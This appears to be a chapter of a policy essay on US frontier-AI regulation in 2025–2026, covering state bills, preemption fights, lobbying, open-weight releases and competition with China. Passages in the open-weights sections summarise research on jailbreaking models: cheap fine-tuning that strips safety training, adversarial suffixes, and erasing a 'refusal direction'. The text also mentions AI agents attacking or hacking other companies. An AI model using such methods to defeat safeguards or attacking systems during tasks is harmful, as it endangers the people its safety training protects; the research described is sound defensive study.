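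Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 (Ticong, 2025, *Anthropic Backs SB 53*). Labour and civil society groups also supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. The final bill partly meets that request by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet certain conditions.

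Dario Amodei described the bargaining in a December 2026 post on X, which 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translates into Chinese. He wrote that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for SB 53, but that the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was at least neutral. Amodei has an interest in blaming others for a weak law. The committee's list of cuts fits his account but does not show which opponents obtained them. If he is right, Anthropic's support helped bring the bill about, but a less willing company determined how much it could demand. The legislature was hardly an obstacle, since the Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0.

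### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman who had worked in the technology industry, and state senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. Jack Clark of Anthropic had worried publicly that the earlier version was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, so Anthropic did not always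 favour the strictest text.

An Illinois bill restored the outside audit that California had dropped. According to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*, the bill required public safety plans, annual summaries of independent testing, whistleblower protections, and incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent severe harm. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support. Capitol Wolf reported that OpenAI said it wanted a national standard for the most capable models.

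Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, told Illinois legislators that three leading developers had reported in their own safety evaluations that their models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. Disclosure laws are perhaps most likely to help in this way, when an outside group gathers what companies have reported and takes it to people who can act on it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

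The sequence from California to Illinois looks much like Lindblom's small steps. California required developers to publish their rules, and Illinois soon required someone to check whether they followed them. Amodei claims that SB 53 let Anthropic pursue stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. But OpenAI wanted other states to copy Illinois and go no further.

### Massachusetts

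In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added rules for frontier AI to an economic development bill. The amendment's text, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), requires large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report must cover models on sale and any materially more capable internal model, and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk. California, by contrast, keeps assessments of internal models confidential.

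An outside auditor would examine once a year whether the developer had complied with the law's disclosure rules. Separately, an independent evaluator would assess the danger of the developer's models at least every 120 days, with access to the most capable ones. The evaluator would say whether it disagreed with the developer's risk report, judge whether the redactions were appropriate, and consider how far the models could automate AI research. It would then publish its findings.

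The amendment would let a developer pay its evaluator if no other source of funds existed, but the payment could not depend on the result, and the evaluator could not be financially dependent on the developer. It tells the attorney general to set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and, if the legislature provides money, arrange public or pooled funding. These provisions address the problem that an evaluator that relies on a few rich clients has a reason not to annoy them. According to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), the rules would cover only developers with revenue above $500 million, and fines would reach $3 million. The maximum fine is 0.6 per cent of the smallest covered company's annual revenue, so the published findings would probably matter more.

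*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Google opposed the rules too, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

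Fowler's comparison is fair about the burden, but it also shows why the evaluations might be worth having. An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own rules may pass a company whose rules are bad. The warning about delay is weaker. The amendment doesn't require developers to hold a release until an evaluation is finished, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Staff would have to spend time answering evaluators' questions, and a company might choose to wait for a favourable report, but a ban would be a much greater burden.

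Anthropic would have to bear the same costs, which is some evidence that it meant what it said. The rule might still benefit it commercially if customers value a reputation for safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had a particular reason to dislike published evaluations, because its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. PYMNTS mentions the attack as background to the dispute.

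Governor Maura Healey, who was trying to build up Massachusetts's AI industry and keep startups from leaving, left AI safeguards out of her version of the economic development bill. The House passed its version, also without safeguards, by 148 votes to 2. Negotiators from the two chambers began talks on 30 July. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), they were still deadlocked in early December, and the bill will expire if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

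### Whether federal law should override the states

Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace the state ones. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in an article quoted in Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 that July. Supporters then failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as actively opposing state rules for frontier models because it fears overregulation.

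OpenAI has consistently wanted one national standard. In March 2025 it proposed that the federal government shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal agencies. When Congress passed nothing, OpenAI encouraged states to adopt matching laws. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Congress should not block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). By December Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed.

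Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, argues that states acting in parallel try out ideas that a single regulator would never reach, which is close to Lindblom's defence of having many decision-makers. On the other side, critics of Amodei's 2025 article said he understated what states wanted to do. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that leading state proposals included audits, liability and even criminal penalties, and the analyst Matthew Mittelsteadt told Reason that 50 transparency laws might make models harder to understand. So far only three states have passed such laws for frontier models, and the laws are similar, so the complaint about a patchwork is mostly a prediction.

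Past preemption laws suggest that the prediction may still be useful to people who want stricter rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress rarely overrides state law without a federal replacement, and that it is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. LawAI, a legal research group, reached a similar view about AI. A new moratorium would need votes from several Democratic senators, so its supporters would have to offer some substantive regulation. By this reasoning, Anthropic's state campaigns press its competitors to accept a federal law, and OpenAI's effort to make state laws match relieves some of that pressure.

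The main federal bill in 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require outside evaluation of frontier developers and override state laws on frontier AI, but leave child safety laws and some others in place. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that the parties in the Senate disagreed about how far a bill should go.

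### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the text was genuine and said it translated policies the company had advocated since June into legal language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test developers' models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from control.

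Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act and collects objections from safety advocates. They made four main complaints:

- Evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.
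- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a model was dangerous, and the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 53, observed that nothing told it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
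- The draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do.
- The department could never tighten the rules, so only Congress could respond if AI became more dangerous. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, said that a law overriding state rules should at least be able to evolve.

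Hashim grants that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, loss of containment and the risks of automated AI research. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's actions in the states. In August the company praised the Massachusetts rules, under which the attorney general would set standards for evaluators. The federal draft contained no such standards and would apparently have overridden the Massachusetts rules.

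Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him. Cimino wrote that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because newer ideas about slowing development were not ready to become law. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. He defended the use of courts, saying the power to block a model could be abused, but agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that Congress should probably reconsider them.

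Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, since some mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible. He also suspected that Anthropic was more worried about the government having too much power over Anthropic than about it having too little power over everyone.

In December, Amodei also conceded that the draft should not have looked like a finished bill and that its preemption clause was too broad. He accepted responsibility, though he had not read the text himself. Drawing on experience, he defended the court procedure by arguing that an agency that must justify itself to a judge has to do careful work, while one that can block any model it likes may never develop rigorous methods and may become lax. This is plausible, and someone without a commercial interest could easily believe it, but it does not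 answer Calvin's objection, since a court can demand good evidence and still weigh the harm on both sides.

The draft helps show whether rivalry among developers restores mutual adjustment, because outsiders found its faults. A newspaper published the text, and lawyers, advocates and independent writers explained what was wrong with it. None of the critics Hashim and Mowshowitz discuss spoke for a rival developer. Competitors had less reason to object to lenient evaluators and a high bar for blocking models, because the same terms would have applied to them too.

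### The super PACs

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It favours a single national framework over a patchwork of state laws. Federal filings show that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave about as much. Brockman acted as an individual, not for OpenAI. Meta set up separate super PACs for state elections.

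Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and is led by two former congressmen, one Democratic and one Republican. Amodei later described this kind of spending as a defence against an anti-regulation coalition. Anthropic's first donation was a fifth of the amount Leading the Future had announced at its launch.

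The super PAC Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. He had written the RAISE Act and supported the right of states to pass such laws. Advertisements against him attacked his earlier work for Palantir, a data company that sells software to immigration authorities, even though Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among the super PAC's backers. Voters who saw them learned little about whether AI developers should report incidents or publish safety plans. Voters in the crowded primary also had many other reasons to choose a candidate, so the vote could hardly serve as a referendum on AI law.

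*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's top-donating employees, unlike the company's president, gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and to groups backing him. Anthropic's employees gave in line with their executives. The OpenAI donations are better evidence of independent judgement, because those employees spent their own money opposing a senior colleague and supporting the same side as a competitor. They also fit a pattern from SB 1047, when employees of companies that opposed the bill signed a letter supporting it.

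### What voters and legislators could choose between

Two funded camps give politicians more freedom than one. If only Leading the Future were spending, a legislator who proposed audits would face a well-funded opponent and might reasonably decide to work on something else. Because Anthropic is funding the other side, that legislator can hope for help. The companies' disagreement also makes it harder to claim that outside evaluation is impossible, since a leading developer has asked for it. Since 2025, voters and legislators have had a wider choice about how closely outsiders should watch for catastrophes than they would have had if developers had been united.

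The choice is much narrower on most other questions. SB 53, the Massachusetts proposal and Anthropic's draft all define the danger as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, which leaves out harm that builds up slowly. The Massachusetts amendment asks the attorney general only to study licensing evaluators for lesser harms. SB 53 creates seats for labour unions and for experts such as ethicists and consumer advocates, three each of 14, on a consortium that will plan a public computing cluster. Wiener carried this provision over from SB 1047, and the consortium has no authority over developers.

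Amodei believes that SB 1047 was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that SB 53 had to meet a similar condition. If legislators believe this too, they will discard a bill that every large developer dislikes, and they will do so before voters hear of it. Lindblom would have called this the privileged position of business. Rivalry weakens this position, because a bill needs only one or two companies to tolerate it, but the companies still decide which bills are worth writing.

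The two camps have not taken over the whole debate either. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft leave child safety laws to the states, and unions and civil society groups campaigned for SB 53 for their own reasons. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", so one developer cannot set the agenda alone with its money and expertise. But a candidate who wanted to slow the replacement of workers, or let the public decide where AI should not be used, would have no obvious reason to expect money from either camp and could face an opponent funded by one of them.

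## Developers of open-weight models against developers of closed ones

Developers have argued about releasing model weights for longer than they have argued about state laws, and the two disputes divide them differently. In July 2026 Meta, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, signed a public letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Meta, Google and OpenAI kept their best models closed at the time, so support for the letter did not simply depend on what a company sold. Meta and OpenAI had each changed their policies on releasing weights, and the dates of those changes help show whether conviction or business came first.

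### What a release changes

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that are set during training and determine how it responds. A closed developer keeps them on its own servers. Customers send text and get an answer back, so the developer can log requests, block dangerous ones, ban a customer, repair a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's sight. They can trace the calculations inside it, fine-tune it for a purpose the developer never considered, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can delete the file from a download site and publish a safer version, but anyone who has the old file can keep using and sharing it. The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that released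 weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A licence helps against a company that breaks its terms, but not against an anonymous attacker.

Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold its training data, so outsiders can study what the model does but not what it learned from. Large models also need expensive hardware. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an 816B-Parameter Open-Weight Model With 1M-Token Context* (2026) cites Apple's figure of more than 36 tokens (word fragments) per second on four linked Macs, a setup that a university or small firm can afford but most households cannot.

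### Scrutiny and power against misuse

The letter's signatories made a safety argument as well as an economic one. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them exposes everyone to the same few points of failure. If anyone can examine a model, they said, more people will find its weaknesses and build safeguards. Open models also let customers keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier, according to the signatories. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that free Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

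In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that people and institutions with competing interests check one another, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability). He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases on bad arguments, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. This is close to Lindblom's early theory, except that an AI agent helps each partisan.

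The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the balance would hold. Zuckerberg plans to sell extra computing power by auction, so a rich litigant would still have the better lawyer. He expects the police and the military to contain misuse because they will have more computing power than criminals, which makes safety depend on unequal computing power. In response to an earlier version of this argument, Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told TIME that not all large actors are benevolent. He expected authoritarian states to use Meta's models to keep themselves in power.

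In a reply to the letter that Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and agreed that they strengthen competition for some uses. But he thought that wide access to powerful models was at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. His example was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

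Safeguards on an open model offer little protection against a determined user. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned one of Meta's models for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the model refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in their tests.

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly defenders can use the same model. A defender who finds a software flaw can publish a fix within days. Zuckerberg points out that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident. The case for openness seems much weaker in biology. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if examples of harm appear. That policy is reasonable for a closed model,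 but nobody could withdraw an open model after it had caused harm.

### Meta and OpenAI change course

Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it within about a week. That July the company let anyone download Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Zuckerberg published his main defence of open models in July 2024. He argued that openness made software more secure, but also said that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away did not undercut its revenue.

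Zuckerberg had left himself room to change his position on open release. In a podcast interview in April 2024, he said that Meta would not release a model if its abilities made release irresponsible. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in July 2025, about a month after Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs division, he wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, though Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised open models would follow. Quartz (2026) adds that Meta was considering selling access to selected partners, so it was losing one of its earlier reasons for giving models away.

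The return to openness was much quicker. Meta signed the letter of 24 July 2026, and four days later Zuckerberg published a post presenting widely available AI as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments. Yet, as Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights on 5 August. On 10 August it released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that Meta would resume open releases. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after launching a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder.

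Meta's statements therefore came before its products in both directions. That order is weaker evidence of conviction than it might seem, because a company plans its releases months ahead and can publish its argument for them at any time. Zuckerberg's reason for resuming is more revealing. He wrote that the new division was now "up and running", which concerns Meta's organisation, not whether release had become safer. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treats the change as a new attempt to rescue a struggling strategy.

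Safety may still have played a part. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that the open model received extra safety training and met the thresholds of Meta's internal risk framework. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to review each release against them. But if danger had been the main consideration, he would probably have explained how the danger had changed.

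OpenAI began by publishing its work and later restricted access to its models. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and published the full weights that November. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. It said that revenue would pay for research, that few customers could run so large a model themselves, and that a closed service made misuse easier to stop. In March 2023, after OpenAI had been selling closed models for almost three years, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever took a firmer position. He told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much and that open release of very powerful AI was a bad idea.

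OpenAI returned to releasing open-weight language models after a competitor did well with one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models, though not all his colleagues agreed. OpenAI announced an open-weight model at the end of March and released it, as gpt-oss, on 5 August, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2.

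OpenAI also joined the 2026 letter late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as absent from the first version. OpenAI was among the 235 signatories that Willison (2026) later counted in *Open letters about AI development*. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as trying to be on both sides, because he supported the open ecosystem while selling closed models.

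These histories are weak evidence of independent judgement. Both companies mostly gave away models weaker than the best closed ones, and neither cited new evidence about misuse when it changed its mind. The other signatories had interests too. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and that Replit gets cheaper models to build on.

Anthropic's position is harder to explain by self-interest alone. American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposed it as protectionist and ineffective, even though it would have protected Anthropic from competitors. But he also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and for action against large-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Both measures would hamper some of the same competitors. Zuckerberg, whose company was trying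 to catch up, defended distillation by arguing that people may learn from whatever they can observe.

### Amodei and Sacks

The August 2026 argument began on the *All-In* podcast, whose hosts include David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, gives both sides. Gavin Baker, another investor, said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said anything like this. Sacks repeated his charge that Anthropic was attempting regulatory capture, meaning that it was using fear of AI to get rules that only it could easily follow.

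Sacks had been making this case for some time. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), from July, he claimed that treating Chinese open models as stolen property would ruin the American companies that build on them. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), published the same month, the adviser Eric Miller argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that a start-up with ten employees could not staff a complicated compliance programme, so its customers would end up buying from a company like Anthropic.

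Amodei answered in a long post on X over the weekend of 15 August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while helping smaller competitors. He cited the exemptions for smaller developers in California's two bills, and said the federal testing he favoured would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He had used a similar defence in October 2025, when, 404 Media reported, he said Anthropic had not supported SB 53 until it exempted all but the largest developers. He also doubted that open weights would spread power very far, arguing that they shift it towards whoever has the most chips.

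Sacks replied that a regulator would become a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China adopted no such constraints. On 21 August he also attacked the idea of an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), Sacks warns that voluntary standards would become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage.

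Amodei's reply deals well with Miller's start-up, which would be exempt. Kahn also fairly points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But Meta is far too large for any exemption, and a start-up that builds on its open models would lose them if a regulator blocked their release.

A rule that treats open and closed models alike could still be harder on open ones. In June Amodei had proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its safety tests, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. A regulator can reverse the release of a closed model, but it cannot recall an open one that people have already downloaded, so it has to judge an open model correctly before release. It would also have to test what an open model could do after someone had removed its safeguards, and some models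 that would pass if closed would therefore fail if open. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss. It trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and judged that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk.

Sacks is therefore right that the rules could shut out some open competitors, though this does not show that Amodei wants that outcome. The rules place an extra burden on open developers because of a real difference in risk. Queues and Chinese competition are drawbacks of regulation, but objecting to them does not solve the problem of a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

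The wider dispute did touch on how fast companies should deploy AI. Zuckerberg opposed any policy that would delay American releases even by a month, while Amodei wanted tests that could stop a release. Both still expected most models to reach the public. The August exchange also revealed little that outsiders could use. Nobody could check Baker's second-hand story, and the exemptions Amodei cited were already in the published bills.

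### Faults that outsiders found

Open weights have exposed more errors than arguments about open weights have. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open chat models built on Meta's Llama to compute strings of apparent gibberish that made a model answer harmful requests. They needed the weights to calculate how each change to the string would affect the answer. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, and occasionally on Anthropic's. Meta's openness thus helped academics find a fault in its competitors' products, and the academics warned the companies before publishing.

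In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found in each one a single pattern of internal activity that controlled whether it refused. Erasing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests while keeping most of its other abilities, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. This showed that the safety training was shallow, which customers of a closed model could have suspected but not demonstrated. Other people soon used the method to publish versions of open models that hardly ever refuse.

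Open weights have also helped people outside the industry find out what a developer used as training data. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely a model was to reproduce a book word for word. Their method needs the probability of each next word, which closed services mostly withhold. One Llama model had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, though the tested models had not memorised most books. Authors with a complaint about training data can use such evidence.

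All these faults are in the models themselves, whereas slow societal harm mostly arises from how people and institutions use them. A researcher with the weights can test whether a model flatters people, but not whether someone who talks to it every day for two years sees less of their friends. The researcher also cannot learn from the weights which jobs employers have stopped filling, or whether a ministry still has staff who could overrule the model's advice. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a faulty model, since their argument depends on AI doing its work well.

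To detect such harm, researchers would need wage records, surveys that follow the same people for years, and logs of what people use AI for. Open weights may make this harder, because nobody has a complete record of what people do with a model on thousands of private machines, whereas a closed developer has logs that a law could require it to share with researchers.

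## Competition between American and Chinese developers

Chinese developers seem to be American developers' most independent rivals. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are subject to a different government, have fewer advanced chips, and release many of their models as open weights. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their different priorities partly to constraints on their industry and partly to Beijing's policies. Companies with such different interests might notice different errors. But when American developers wrote to the US government about China in 2025, they mostly cited China as a reason to grant their requests.

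### What four companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their submissions, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes Meta's.

| Company | How it used China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As a rival throughout, "determined to overtake us by 2030" | Relief from state laws; a right to train on copyrighted works; easier exports to friendly countries |
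| Anthropic | As a rival that American chips could strengthen; R1 as a warning about untested models | Government testing of powerful models; tighter chip controls; better security at developers |
| Google | By name only on patents, otherwise as part of a "global AI competition" | Relief from state laws; a right to train on copyrighted works; lighter export rules for cloud companies |
| Meta | As the winner if America restricted open models | No export controls on open models; an executive order allowing training on copyrighted works |

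OpenAI (2025) argued that burdensome state laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It counted 781 state AI bills that year and named SB 1047 as an example of the laws it wanted federal protection from. On copyright, it argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, and that the race would be "effectively over" if American developers could not do the same.

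Anthropic (2025) tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 could yet give dangerous help, but it wanted the government to be able to examine the next such model quickly, whether foreign or domestic. It also said that developers like itself should have to run tests of this kind if the evidence showed a critical risk.

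China seems to have changed the companies' arguments more than their positions. Platformer notes that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for the same policies before most people had heard of DeepSeek. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) makes much the same requests as OpenAI on state laws and copyright but hardly mentions China, which suggests that the requests did not depend on the rivalry with China.

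The companies did disagree about chips. Anthropic wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and to reduce the number of advanced chips that many other countries could buy without review. Google, which sells cloud computing abroad, complained that the existing rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but move more countries into the top one. A legislator could learn from comparing these positions, although Google's and OpenAI's positions suited their plans to sell abroad.

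OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did agree on deployment. All three wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster and data centres to get more electricity. Anthropic proposed finding every case in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and adding AI to the work. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found that support for infrastructure, permissive copyright rules and overriding state laws was common across the technology industry's submissions.

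More than 400 Hollywood figures also wrote to the White House asking it not to weaken copyright. They argued that AI companies could negotiate licences as other industries do. This answers the claim that licensing is impractical, but not the claim that paying for licences would hand victory to China. Platformer thought the second claim absurd, and OpenAI offered no estimate of what licences would cost or how much they would set back American developers.

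The administration's plan, published in July, directed a government testing office to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for safety testing and said many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission, but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards.

### Whether a lead justifies fewer rules

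Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls the exchange of safety rules for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doesn't dispute that countries are racing. He asks whether dropping the rules would make the winner safer, and argues that it would do so only if three assumptions held:

1. **A lead lasts.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
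2. **Rules slow developers down a lot.** He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped to create the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
3. **The extra speed adds more to security than the lost oversight takes away.** He expects the opposite: more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control.

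Each country deregulates because it fears the other, and both become less safe. Abiri thinks the belief in deregulation persists because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories.

His first reply needs qualification, because the gap hasn't closed. American government testers estimated in spring 2026 that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months that November. But individual abilities can spread faster. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. America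 could therefore stay ahead for years while each dangerous ability remained exclusive for only a few months. That is enough for Abiri's argument, because the abandoned rules would still be missing when the ability spread.

The second reply is weaker. As Abiri notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. Regulators can measure exhaust emissions, but they have no equally settled measure of how dangerous a model is, so an AI rule could more easily require useless work.

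Abiri's opponents can argue that losing the lead is itself a danger. If an authoritarian government had the most powerful AI, American safety rules would not restrain it. A lead also gives a developer time to test a model before a competitor catches up, and defenders time to repair the flaws it finds. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* argues for keeping the lead through chip controls so that the technology develops in line with American values.

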